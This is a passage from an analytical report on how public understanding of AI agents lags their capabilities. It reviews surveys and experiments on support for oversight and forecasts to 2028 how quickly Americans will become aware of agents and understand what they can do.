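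If ignorance of agents were reducing demand for oversight, people who know more about AI should want more of it. The evidence is mixed. Future of Life Institute (2025), a campaign group that warns about advanced AI, found that Americans who scored high on AI knowledge were more likely than others to see the risks as good reasons not to develop advanced AI. In Annenberg's survey, heavy users of AI were slightly less likely than non-users to think the government had done too little (63% against 71%). That difference could be due to chance, since its margin of error is about 9 points with groups of that size.

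The evidence on age is also mixed. The AI Policy Institute found that 41% of voters aged 18 to 34 were concerned about AI, compared with 73% of those aged 65 and over, who use AI less. But in Annenberg's survey, people under 30 and people over 65 were about equally likely to say the government had done too little. Neither heavy use nor a good score on a general quiz shows that someone knows what an agent can do.

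### Making an AI seem autonomous

In a more direct test, Pauketat and colleagues ran four experiments in which they changed what people believed about an AI and then asked what rules they wanted. The AI was Corion, an invented "smart artificial assistant" that does calculations, solves problems and searches for information.

In the first experiment, 254 Americans read one of two descriptions of Corion. In the autonomous version, Corion could turn itself on at any time. When a breeze cooled the room, it switched itself on, gave up its goal of doing calculations and read about wind and heat instead. In the other version, Corion could never turn itself on and stayed off until someone needed a calculation. Both groups then read that Corion's boss had blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime.

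Participants rated how much Corion could control itself and decide its own goals, which is close to perceived agency. Readers of the autonomous version gave it an average of 75 out of 100, and the other participants gave it 12. Few news stories could change perceived agency that much. The autonomous version made AI in general seem more harmful, by 0.28 standard deviations, but it raised support for bans on advanced AI by only 0.12 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

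The second experiment, with 256 people, varied Corion's feelings instead. In one version it took intense pleasure in the breeze, and in the other it felt nothing. The sentient version raised perceived harm by 0.32 standard deviations and support for bans by 0.30. It also raised Corion's perceived autonomy by about 37 points out of 100, although the description was about senses and emotions. Participants may have wanted bans partly because they assumed that a machine with feelings would also act on its own.

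The third and fourth experiments, with 741 and 1,451 people, combined the two descriptions, presenting Corion as autonomous, sentient, both or neither. The researchers labelled the two lists of facts as about autonomy and sentience in the third experiment, but removed the labels in the fourth in case they clashed with how people normally think about the two ideas.

For these experiments, Pauketat and colleagues report F statistics, which compare the difference between groups with the variation inside them. When two groups are of similar size and N people take part in total, the difference in standard deviations is roughly

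d ≈ 2√(F/N)

In the fourth experiment, the effect of autonomy on perceived harm had an F of 4.10, so d was about 2√(4.10/1451), or 0.11. Its effect on support for bans had an F of only 0.01, so d was less than 0.01. In the table below, brackets mark the sizes of effects that were not statistically significant.

| Experiment | People | Autonomy: perceived harm | Autonomy: support for bans | Sentience: perceived harm | Sentience: support for bans |
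|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | up 0.28 | (0.12) | – | – |
| 2 | 256 | – | – | up 0.32 | up 0.30 |
| 3 | 741 | up 0.24 | (0.06) | (0.02) | down 0.15 |
| 4 | 1,451 | up 0.11 | (less than 0.01) | (0.06) | (0.01) |

Describing Corion as autonomous made AI seem more harmful in every experiment but never clearly increased support for bans. Describing it as sentient increased support for bans in one experiment, reduced it in another and had no effect in the largest, so the effect is probably small or zero. The description of Corion's feelings raised its perceived autonomy by about 0.4 standard deviations, even when people were also told whether it could act independently.

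In the fourth experiment, fear of autonomous AI rose so little that any resulting increase in support for bans would have been hard to detect, so the result is weak evidence that people can come to fear autonomous AI without wanting rules for it. Perceived harm and support for bans had a correlation of 0.58. Even if that correlation arose entirely because fear makes people want bans, a rise of 0.11 in perceived harm would raise support for bans by only about 0.06 (0.58 × 0.11). The margin of error was about 0.10, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect of that size. An experiment would need more than 8,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it. In the first experiment, the same calculation predicts a rise of 0.14 in support for bans, close to the 0.12 that Pauketat and colleagues observed.

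A more serious limitation is that the policy scale covered only bans on advanced AI. It averaged agreement with three statements, including one calling for a global ban on developing "AI-enhanced humans" and another about a ban on developing sentience in AI. Someone who has just learned that agents can act alone might want them to ask before spending money or keep a record of what they did, or might want the company to be liable for their mistakes, but has no particular reason to want a ban on AI-enhanced humans. The experiments therefore show that perceived agency has little effect on support for bans, but they did not test whether it affects support for supervising agents.

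Seeing more agency in a machine could also weaken support for some kinds of control. In the first experiment, the autonomous description made people more willing to agree that AIs deserve respect and that damaging them without their consent is wrong. That effect, 0.44 standard deviations, was larger than the effect on perceived harm. A person who thinks an agent has goals of its own may fear it more and also be more uneasy about switching it off. Learning that an agent has access to a bank account should not cause that unease, because it only tells the person what the agent is permitted to do.

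### Support without priority

AI matters little to most people compared with other issues, but polls that ask only about AI don't show this. In a May 2026 Fox News poll, 77% of registered voters said it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to regulate AI. In July, Gallup (2026) asked 1,200 adults to name the country's most important problem in their own words. Fewer than 0.5% named advances in computers or technology, while 28% named the government or poor leadership and 12% named immigration.

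The two results are compatible. A voter can call AI regulation urgent, say the same about rent and health care, and think of other problems first when nobody mentions AI. Gallup's categories may undercount concern about AI, since someone who fears losing a job to it could have answered "unemployment". Gallup also finished its interviews before the break-ins became public.

After the November elections, however, Brent Buchanan, a pollster whose firm works for Republicans, found that AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1% (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). By comparison, about four in ten voters called the economy the most important issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy (PBS News, 2026, *AP Voter Poll*). Yet when Buchanan's firm asked which industries the Democrats should crack down on, people placed AI companies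 and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies.

A rough calculation shows why politicians can ignore a policy that nearly everyone supports. Let s be the share of voters who support it, o the share who oppose it, and w the share on each side who would vote on that issue alone. A candidate who backs the policy gains

net votes = w(s − o)

Quinnipiac's figures show 86% support for independent safety standards and 9% opposition. If 1% of people vote based on this issue, a candidate who backs the standards gains about 0.8 percentage points. If another issue divides the public 55 to 45 but 30% of people vote based on it, the candidate who takes the majority's side gains 3 points, almost four times as much, even though the majority is much smaller.

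Raising support for safety standards to 95%, with 5% opposed, would increase the gain only to 0.9 points, while raising w from 1% to 3% would increase it to 2.3 points. Few people still need persuading that oversight is a good idea, so if their outdated picture of AI reduces political pressure, it probably does so by making oversight seem less important to them.

Neither party has a clear advantage on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% thought neither could do a good job. A voter who cares about agents may not know which candidate to support. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, told a *Newsweek* event that the voters he heard "weren't really mad about any one very specific thing happening with AI". He said they felt that the world was changing too fast for them to control.

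Data centres are the exception. Mills reports that on election day the side against development won 40 of 41 local ballot measures, and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that large majorities of voters opposed building data centres in their own community. Voters could decide on data centres directly in these measures, without having to rank AI above the economy. They had no similar vote on what agents may do without approval.

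### When opinion changes the law

In *The Impact of Public Opinion on Public Policy* (2003), which Pauketat and colleagues cite, the sociologist Paul Burstein reviewed research on how far governments follow public opinion. He found that opinion affected policy in about three-quarters of the cases researchers had tested, and had more effect on issues people cared about. Interest groups and elites did not usually cancel out this effect.

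The three-quarters figure in Burstein's review is weaker evidence than it seems that public opinion will shape rules on agents. Researchers mostly study issues prominent enough for pollsters to ask about repeatedly, and whether agents must keep logs is, for now, an obscure issue. If opinion matters less on obscure issues, the true average across all issues is below three-quarters.

Public attention also fades. In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs described an *issue-attention cycle*. At first only specialists and a few activists worry about a problem. A dramatic event then alarms the public, which expects a quick solution. As people learn what a solution would cost and who would pay, many become discouraged or bored. Another issue then takes over, although the problem may be no smaller. Downs thought that laws and government agencies created during the period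 of alarm often survive it. A government is therefore better placed to act if it has a bill ready when an AI agent causes a scandal, because people may lose interest before it can draft one.

The summer's break-ins and the polls that followed look like the start of such a cycle, and by November hardly anyone based their vote on AI. Nobody measured how many people would have done so in September, though, so voters' attention may not have faded. Downs expected attention to fade mainly from problems that hurt only a minority of people and no longer make exciting news, but agents are changing so quickly that they could keep causing new alarm.

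Alarm is not the only thing that moves demand. In *The Public as Thermostat* (1995), the political scientist Christopher Wlezien argued that people's demand for more of a policy depends on how much they already have. If W is the level of oversight people want and O is the level in force, their demand for more is

D = W − O

When the government increases oversight, public demand for more oversight falls, as a thermostat turns the heating down when a room warms up. Wlezien found this pattern in American opinion on public spending, particularly on defence, where people wanted smaller increases after spending had gone up. The model works only if people notice what the government has done.

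Recent British opinion is consistent with this. Parker reports that in 2024, 72% of people said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up 10 points from 2022–23. The Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful models before the 2024 election, but eighteen months later it had not proposed a bill. Demand for oversight therefore grew while oversight stayed low. AI also became much more powerful and widely used over those years, so W may have risen too.

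### What people would let an agent do

Lawmakers can't infer what to require from general support for "human control". They could require an agent to get approval before it acts, which can prevent mistakes. They could require it to keep a log, which helps people find mistakes later. Or they could make the company pay for damage, which gives it a reason to avoid future mistakes. Someone who pictures AI as a chat assistant may see no need for an approval rule.

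When a question describes an agent's task, most people set strict limits. In April, YouGov (2026) asked 1,000 Americans how much they would be comfortable letting an AI shopping agent spend without their final approval.

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Would not let an AI shop for them at all | 56% |
| Would approve every purchase | 24% |
| Would allow more than $25 without approval | 10% |

That leaves about 10% who would allow only smaller sums. Four in five would not let an agent spend any money on its own. This is good evidence against the view that people who know little about agents are relaxed about them.

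People who already use AI for small household tasks are more willing to let it shop for them. Among the 19% who had used AI to find recipes, 34% would refuse to let it shop for them, which implies that about 61% of everyone else would refuse. Of the recipe users, 22% would let it spend more than $25 without asking. If recipe users are more willing because using AI builds trust, people will loosen the limits they set on it as more of them use it, whether or not they learn anything about what agents do.

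The limits people set on their own AI agents can be weaker than they look. Someone who lets an agent make purchases of up to $25 might think $25 is the most they could lose, but an agent that makes twenty purchases of $24 has spent $480. Personal limits also cover only the agents a person controls. Someone who refuses to let an AI make purchases for them still has no control over the agent their bank uses to handle complaints.

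People are equally strict about AI that others use. Rutgers asked Americans what part AI should play in deciding who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or earlier medical treatment. Fewer than one in ten would let it decide alone, and about half (45% to 54%, depending on the decision) wanted it to have no part. About a third (34%) would let it assist a human with hiring decisions, and 26% with parole decisions. The Program for Public Consultation (2026) found that 79% supported a treaty banning AI weapons that can fire without a direct human command, with almost equal support among Republicans and Democrats.

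In Britain, NatCen found that 65% of respondents would be more comfortable with AI if they could appeal its decisions to a human, and 61% if they could find out how it makes decisions. An appeal comes after the decision, so a right to appeal allows an agent far more autonomy than requiring a human to approve everything first.

Disclosure is especially popular, and people can want it without first understanding agents. In the Rutgers survey, 76% wanted companies to say when AI makes decisions about customers, and fewer than 6% disagreed. Such disclosure would cover an agent that approves or refuses refunds, and it would shorten the perception lag because people would find out that they had dealt with an agent.

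Writing an approval rule means settling details that no poll about human control can settle. A pilot in Utah, which began in October, lets an AI from the company Nolla Health prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review describes the rules in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients put on their skin. A physician's part in its decisions then shrinks in stages:

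| Patients | What a physician does |
|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | approves every prescription beforehand |
| 101 to 500 | reviews the decisions afterwards |
| After 500 | checks a weekly sample |

The pilot gives the AI more autonomy as evidence about its decisions accumulates, but the list of treatments limits what it may do throughout. If it reached 10,000 patients with one prescription each, physicians would approve 1% of the prescriptions in advance, review another 4% afterwards, and check only samples of the remaining 95%. People who want AI "under human control" could reasonably disagree about whether that is enough, because some might see a doctor as in charge at every stage while others might see the AI as prescribing alone after the hundredth patient.

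### Does the lag matter if demand is already high?

Most people already want more oversight than they have, so an out-of-date picture of AI may do little harm. In Britain, nine in ten people want independent regulation, yet in December 2025 the responsible minister, Liz Kendall, ruled out a "big all-encompassing bill". Teaching the public about agents would not have removed that obstacle. Officials can also regulate agents without waiting for the public to learn about them, as Utah did.

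But a poll can show that people want more oversight without showing how much more. In Wlezien's terms, most polls record whether D is positive and say little about its size. Suppose the level of oversight a person wants, W, is proportional to how much autonomy they think agents have. If c is the constant of proportion, A the real autonomy and P the public's estimate, then the public asks for less than it would with accurate beliefs, by

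shortfall = cA − cP = c × perception gap

The more the public underestimates the agency of the AI agents in use, the further its demand for oversight falls short of what it would want if it knew what agents do. This shortfall may not appear in polls until the government acts. In a hypothetical example, on a scale of oversight from 0 to 10, the public wants a level of 3 but would want 8 if it knew what agents do, so the shortfall is 5.

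| Oversight in force | Answer from a public that is behind (W = 3) | Answer from an informed public (W = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | too little | too little |
| 4 | too much | too little |

When oversight is at level 1, both publics give the same answer, so a result like Annenberg's 68% can't show whether people are behind. If a modest law raises oversight to 4, the public that is behind thinks the government has gone too far, and companies could cite the polls to resist a stronger law. The lag would therefore weaken oversight by hindering the second law rather than the first.

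This reasoning depends on people wanting more oversight when they think agents have more autonomy, which the experiments about Corion neither confirmed nor ruled out. Fear from other sources could also offset part of the shortfall in demand for oversight. People who think AI has feelings, or who expect superintelligence within five years, may want strict rules even if they know nothing about agents.

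A survey by the AI Policy Institute gives more direct evidence that people aim their demand for oversight at the wrong target. In it, 57% supported banning local data centres, but only 38% did when the options included safety standards. So a third of the support for a ban seems to have come from people who preferred safety standards. Only 6% wanted to allow data centres with no rules for AI. The institute wants safety standards, so another pollster should repeat the question, but a drop of 19 points is large.

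Blocking a data centre may limit how many agents can run in the future, but it doesn't change what today's agents are allowed to do with a customer's account. People who oppose a data centre because they want AI under control therefore gain little of that control when the project fails, although those who object to noise or higher electricity bills do get what they want.

People's own experience could easily lead them to demand oversight mainly of the agents they encounter. *Proceed with Caution* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that American voters worry most about immediate risks to themselves and their families. These include a building site down the road or a shopping agent with a credit card. An agent used internally by an insurance company may be just as dangerous to them, but nothing prompts them to think about it. Beliefs about blame can also shift demand away from oversight of agents. Someone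 who assumes that a person ordered every step an agent took will ask for penalties for misuse, and more Americans already worry about people misusing AI than about autonomous agents.

An experiment could compare these effects. Researchers could tell half of a large sample, accurately and without alarming language, what agents now do without approval, and tell the other half nothing. Both halves would then say whether they want more regulation, rank AI against other issues, and choose between particular rules, such as requiring logs for agents or banning new data centres. Quinnipiac already found 86% support for safety standards, so the first question would probably show little difference. If the lag weakens oversight by keeping AI low among people's priorities, the informed half should rank AI higher. If the lag misdirects demand, the informed half should be more likely to choose rules about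 what agents may do.

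## How long the lag is likely to last

By the end of 2028, most Americans will probably have heard something about AI agents, but only a minority are likely to know what an agent can do with their accounts and money. No pollster seems to have asked about agents year after year, so a forecast has to start from how quickly people learned about chatbots.

### Extrapolating awareness

News of a product often spreads along a logistic curve, which is shaped like an S. Growth is slow while few people know about it, fastest when half do, and slow again when only a few are left to hear. If p is the share of people who have heard a lot about something, then

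log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

If a share follows a logistic curve, its log-odds rise by the same amount every year and are zero when the share is 50%. In Pew Research Center's surveys, the share of Americans who had heard a lot about chatbots rose from 28% to 44% in a year and a half, so its log-odds rose from −0.94 to −0.24, or 0.47 a year. The log-odds for the share who had heard a lot about AI in general rose by about 0.30 a year between late 2022 and early 2026.

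If p₀ is the share who have heard a lot about agents today and r is the yearly rise in log-odds, the time until half the public has heard a lot is

years = ln((1 − p₀) / p₀) / r

| Share who have heard a lot today (assumed) | Years to 50% at the chatbot rate | Years to 50% at the rate for AI in general |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.3 | 9.7 |
| 10% | 4.7 | 7.2 |
| 20% | 3.0 | 4.5 |

Neither rate is exact. In 2026 Pew changed its question about AI in general, and leaving out that year's survey raises the slower rate to 0.37. Pew reported no change to the chatbot question, but two surveys are too few to show whether growth is slowing. Sampling error is a smaller problem, which could move the chatbot rate of 0.47 by about 0.07 in either direction if both surveys were about the same size.

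The starting level is the weakest part of the calculation. Visa's *The rise of agentic AI* (2026) comes closest to measuring it. It reported in February that 27% of Canadians were familiar with agentic AI, while nearly 70% recognised generative AI tools such as ChatGPT. Visa has a commercial interest in agents that shop, and the 27% figure measures familiarity, not how many people have heard a lot about agents. In 2024, 72% of Americans had heard at least a little about chatbots and 28% had heard a lot, a difference of 1.9 in log-odds. If 27% of Canadians have heard at least a little about agents, the same difference would mean that only about 5% have heard a lot.

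Figures on use also suggest a low starting level. In March 2026, 9% of Americans who had used AI in the past week told Ipsos (2026) that they had at some point used a system that completed tasks autonomously. About half of adults had used AI that week, so this is roughly 4.5% of all adults. By contrast, 33% of Americans had used a chatbot when 28% had heard a lot about chatbots.

The summer's news has probably raised awareness of agents since then, so 10% is a reasonable guess for the share of the public that has heard a lot about them as of December 2026. Starting from 10%, that share would reach half between 2031 and 2034.

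An estimate based on chatbots gives an earlier date. At 0.47 a year, the share of people who had heard a lot about chatbots would have passed 50% in about August 2026, less than four years after ChatGPT's release. The same delay after the 2025 launch of ChatGPT's agent ends in 2029. That date is more likely to be too early than too late, because people could try ChatGPT by typing a question, while an agent is of little use until its owner trusts it with an account.

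### How much agents could grow in the meantime

Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grows 4.6-fold a year, which would make it about 97 times as large in three years. Growth may well slow, but even if three years brought only as much growth as 18 months would at the current rate, capacity would still increase about 10-fold (4.6 to the power of 1.5). Starting from the highest level in the table and using the faster rate for awareness, the share of people who had heard a lot about agents would grow only 2.5-fold over the same three years, from 20% to 50%.

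Capacity is not use, though, and even if agents used all the new capacity, the number of people using agents need not grow nearly as much:

computing used = people × tasks per person × computing per task

Suppose that in three years each user gives agents five times as many tasks and each task needs five times as much computing (both numbers are invented). A 97-fold increase in computing would then support only 3.9 times as many users. If the number of American users grew by the same factor, the share of adults who have used an agent would rise from 4.5% to about 17%. About five in six adults would still have no firsthand experience of agents, although agents would be doing far more work.

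Computing per task could also rise without any change in autonomy, for example if models reason for longer before answering. The 97-fold figure is therefore an upper limit on how much more agents could do, and a poor estimate of how far the public will fall behind.

### How fast other beliefs about AI have changed

Awareness is not the only thing that can lag. Converting other survey results to log-odds allows us to compare how quickly they change. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) found that 65% of American adults had used a large language model in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025. Bitkom, a German industry association, asked 1,003 people by telephone when AI would noticeably change society (*Künstliche Intelligenz in Deutschland*, 2026). King's College London reported how many people in Britain thought AI had more risks than benefits.

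| Belief or experience | Change | Log-odds a year |
|---|---|---|
| Had heard a lot about chatbots (US) | 28% to 44% in 1.5 years | 0.47 |
| AI is already changing society (Germany) | 32% to 42% in a year | 0.43 |
| Used a language model in the past week (US) | 52% to 65% in about 1.3 years | about 0.4 |
| Had heard a lot about AI (US) | 26% to 48% in 3.2 years | 0.30 |
| AI has more risks than benefits (UK) | 48% to 52% in 2.7 years | 0.06 |

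The levels in the table are less reliable than they look. In March, two months before Rainie and Anderson's survey, Ipsos found that only about half of Americans had used AI in the past week. The rates of change still suggest that people notice AI around them several times faster than they change their minds about whether it is good or bad, so a forecast for agents shouldn't use the same rate for both.

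### What could shorten the lag

People could learn a lot from a serious incident in a week, but the break-ins of summer 2026 don't seem to have changed general opinion much. In February, Pew found that 63% of Americans thought AI was moving too quickly. The AP-NORC poll after the break-ins found 64%, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). The pollsters and wording differed, so the comparison could miss a small change. People might learn more if an agent emptied thousands of customers' bank accounts, because news reports would have to explain who had given it access.

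More people will probably use AI at work than use shopping agents. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) reports that in July, 20% of employed Americans said AI now did all or nearly all of at least one task they or their team used to give to a colleague or contractor. Delegating a whole task is much closer to using an agent than asking a question is. But AI usually helps with only part of a task. Full delegation was most common in software design, and even there only 10% of the people who do that work had handed over all or nearly all of it. A worker who receives a finished spreadsheet may also learn little about which files the AI opened to make it.

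The 2028 presidential campaign could make agents a national issue, especially if candidates blame them for job losses. The campaign would be more likely to make people aware of agents than to help them understand the technology, since a candidate can attack "AI agents" without describing what one does. AI drove only about 1% of votes in the November 2026 elections, so candidates have little reason to campaign on it.

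Disclosure rules could do more than any of these, because they would reach people who have never knowingly dealt with an agent. Take the earlier example in which agents do 80% of AI's work and people recognise 5% of it. Agents then make up 17% of the AI work people see. If disclosure raised the 5% to 30%, agents' visible share would be

0.8 × 0.3 / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2) = 55%

Ordinary customers could then learn from experience that AI mostly takes actions. Colorado's law is much narrower and would not require a company to mention the agent that handled a refund.

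### What could prolong it

Without such rules, most agents will stay out of sight. Consumer Reports' *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services 2025 Survey* (2026) of 4,073 American adults found that 46% thought they had encountered AI in a financial company's customer service chatbot, but only 16% thought they had encountered it in an automated credit decision. Consumer Reports thinks people have probably dealt with AI more often than they know. In Britain, NatCen found a similar difference between visible and hidden uses of AI.

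The word "agent" is another obstacle, since people use it for chatbots, robots and estate agents as well as for software that acts. Consumer Reports asked survey respondents whether they had ever used a financial AI agent, after explaining the term and telling them not to count transfers on a preset schedule. Only 1% said yes, and most of those described ordinary automation such as overdraft protection or fraud alerts. Another 29% weren't sure. As companies call more products agents, more people could think they have heard a lot about agents while their idea of an agent gets vaguer.

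Product names may not help shorten the lag. Bitkom found that 72% of German AI users did not know Claude and 72% did not know Perplexity, although both companies had been selling agents for some time.

Awareness of agents could also stop rising early. In the latest survey, the share of Americans who had heard a lot about AI in general was almost unchanged, at just below half. If awareness of agents levels off at the same point, it will never reach 50%, even though the logistic formula always gives a date for reaching it.

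### What experts expect the public to believe

The few published forecasts of public opinion on AI concern whether people will believe AI has feelings rather than whether they will believe it acts autonomously. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) asked experts what share of citizens, ten years after the first digital mind is created, would believe that digital minds exist.

| Group | Median forecast of public belief | Group's guess at that median |
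|---|---|---|
| Philosophy, science and social science | 66% | 61.7% |
| Forecasting | 64% | 57.5% |
| AI research and policy | 57.5% | 53.9% |
| Research on digital minds | 55% | 46.6% |

All four groups guessed too low, though none of the differences was statistically significant. The forecasts imply a long lag, with between a third and nearly half of the public still unconvinced after a decade. In the 2024 AIMS survey, 17% of Americans already thought sentient AI existed. If belief rose from 17% to 60% over ten years, its log-odds would grow by 0.2 a year, less than half the rate at which awareness of chatbots grew.

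Experts are not reliable judges of public opinion. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), AI researchers and members of the public estimated the probability that an AI with subjective experience would exist by 2034, and then guessed what both groups would say. The researchers' median was 25% and the public's was 30%, yet the typical member of each group expected the other group to say 50%. An official who relied on such guesses might spend money correcting a belief that few people held.

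Comparing the public with experts also doesn't show who is behind, since experts change their minds too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes two surveys that asked AI researchers when machines would have a 50% chance of reaching high-level intelligence. The median answer was 2060 in 2022 and 2047 a year later. A member of the public who said 2047 in 2022 would have been 13 years earlier than the expert median, but would have matched it the next year. The researchers' answers also depended heavily on the wording of the question.

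The public doesn't seem slow to recognize AI's effects in general. Rainie and Anderson found that 63% of Americans thought AI already heavily influenced their daily routine or would within five years, and only 16% thought it never would. In Germany, 76% expected AI to noticeably change society within five years. But people can expect these effects and still think of AI as something that only responds to questions.

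### Forecasts to the end of 2028

The probabilities below are judgements based on these rates and apply to American adults. Each range shows how much the probability could change under other reasonable assumptions.

| Result by the end of 2028 | Probability | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness: half have heard at least a little about AI agents | 85% | 70–95% |
| Awareness: half have heard a lot | 10% | 5–20% |
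| Understanding: half know that an agent can pay without asking again | 35% | 20–50% |
| Understanding: half answer four questions about an agent correctly | 10% | 5–20% |
| Perceived agency: half think their AI assistant has intentions | 30% | 20–45% |
| Oversight: half prefer a law requiring approval of agents' spending to leaving it to companies and users | 80% | 65–90% |
| Oversight: 5% name AI as the country's most important problem | 30% | 15–45% |

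The first forecast is fairly safe. The share of Americans who had heard at least a little about chatbots rose by 0.64 log-odds a year, and the share for AI in general rose by about 0.46. At those rates, Visa's figure of 27% in February 2026 would rise to 69% or 57% by the end of 2028. It is much less likely that a majority will have heard a lot. After two more years at the rates in the first table, that share would be between 9% and 39%, depending on the starting level. To go from 10% to 50%, awareness would have to grow more than twice as fast as it did for chatbots.

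People learn what a product is for sooner than they learn how it works, so many will probably know by 2028 that an agent can buy something. Fewer will know that it can use a card already stored in an account, or that it can go on working after they close the app. With some earlier technologies, it took more than seven years for half of users to understand an automated system, and ChatGPT's agent will be only about three and a half years old at the end of 2028.

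Perceived agency is the hardest to forecast. In Verasight's 2025 survey, 37% of Americans thought their AI assistant had intentions. If that share rises by 0.06 log-odds a year, as negative views of AI did in Britain, it will reach about 42% by the end of 2028. If it rises by 0.2 a year, the rate implied by the experts' forecasts about digital minds, it will reach 53%. Agents that act unprompted might speed up the rise, but people may also see their work as ordinary automation. Beliefs about whether AI can feel could move in a different direction, so a rise in them would not confirm this forecast.

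Support for an approval rule already looks strong. In the Consumer Reports survey, between 56% and 74% of Americans were at least somewhat uncomfortable with a financial agent doing each of five things without approval each time. Applying for a loan or credit card worried them most. Only 6% thought customers should bear most of the responsibility if an agent's decision cost them money. The main reason to doubt the strength of this support is distrust of government. When asked what would make them more comfortable with such agents, 45% chose being able to approve each action, but only 23% chose regulation by a government agency. Some people may want to approve every purchase and still not want a law about it. In Pew's February survey, 67% had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024.

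In Gallup's July poll, fewer than 0.5% of respondents named advances in computers or technology as the country's most important problem. That share would have to grow more than tenfold to reach 5%. This could happen in a presidential election year with visible job losses or a large fraud, but it is unlikely.

### Questions that would settle the forecasts

A pollster could settle the awareness forecasts by asking one question every year without changing its wording:

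> Have you heard or read a lot, a little, or nothing at all about AI agents, meaning AI that can carry out tasks such as booking a trip or buying a product without asking you to approve each step?

The definition makes people less likely to answer about chatbots, but it may also remind some of them of things they would not have called agents, so half the sample should get the question without it. The pollster should also ask about an invented kind of AI, since anyone who claims to have heard a lot about it is probably exaggerating about agents too.

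For understanding, the question has to mix true statements with false ones:

> Someone connects an AI agent to a shopping account with a saved payment card and asks it to buy a printer for under $200. Is each statement about today's AI agents true or false, or are you not sure?
>
> 1. If the settings allow it, the agent can pay for the printer without asking again.
> 2. Some agents can keep working after the person closes the app.
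> 3. An employee of the AI company has to approve the purchase.
> 4. The agent can't use the card unless the person types in the card number.

The first two statements are true and the last two are false. Someone who guessed every time would get all four right about 6% of the time. The forecast about payment uses only the first statement. With the same correction for guessing as in the chatbot quiz, 75% of people answering correctly would mean that half the public knows the answer.

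A third question could be how well people can explain AI agents, copying the wording of the UK government's survey question about AI. The answers would show how many people think they understand agents, and comparing them with the quiz results would show how many of those people are wrong.

A pollster could settle the forecast on perceived agency by asking at least 2,000 people Verasight's question about intentions, which originally went to 353. For the approval rule, respondents should choose between "a law should require AI agents to get a person's approval before spending that person's money" and "companies and users should decide this for themselves", with half of them seeing the second option first. Gallup already regularly asks its question about the most important problem.

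Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) presents the first wave of a survey that would suit the new questions. The survey began in October, polls about 2,000 American adults each month, and will repeat its core questions. It already excludes people who claim to use a fictitious AI service. Two waves a year apart could show that awareness was growing, but might not show which of the two rates was right. If awareness started at 10%, it would reach about 15% after a year at the faster rate and about 13% at the slower one, and the margin of error for the change is also around 2 points. Combining several months' answers would make it clear which rate was right.

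### What would prove the forecasts wrong

If the share of people who have heard a lot about agents rose from 10% to more than 20% within a year, that would be an early sign that the extrapolated estimate of 2031 to 2034 is too late. The log-odds would have grown by more than 0.8, well above the rate for chatbots. A first survey that found 30% or more would show that the assumed starting level was far too low. If most people answered the four questions correctly in 2027, the comparison with earlier technologies would have failed, because people would have learned about agents much faster than they learned about Facebook's feed.

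One surprising result can't refute a probability of 10% or 30%, but the forecasts as a group can do badly. If f is the probability given to a result, and o is 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, the usual penalty, called the Brier score, is

score = (f − o)²

A result with a probability of 10% scores 0.81 if it happens and 0.01 if it doesn't. If the seven probabilities in the table are right, their average score should be about 0.16. An average above 0.25 would be worse than answering 50% every time. The results are not independent, because a single large scandal could make several of them more likely at once. A bad score might therefore come from one mistake about how likely such a scandal was.

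The lag could also end without public perception changing. After a wave of fraud, banks and shops might refuse any purchase by an agent unless a person confirmed it. People who had always assumed that AI needs permission before it spends money would then be right.
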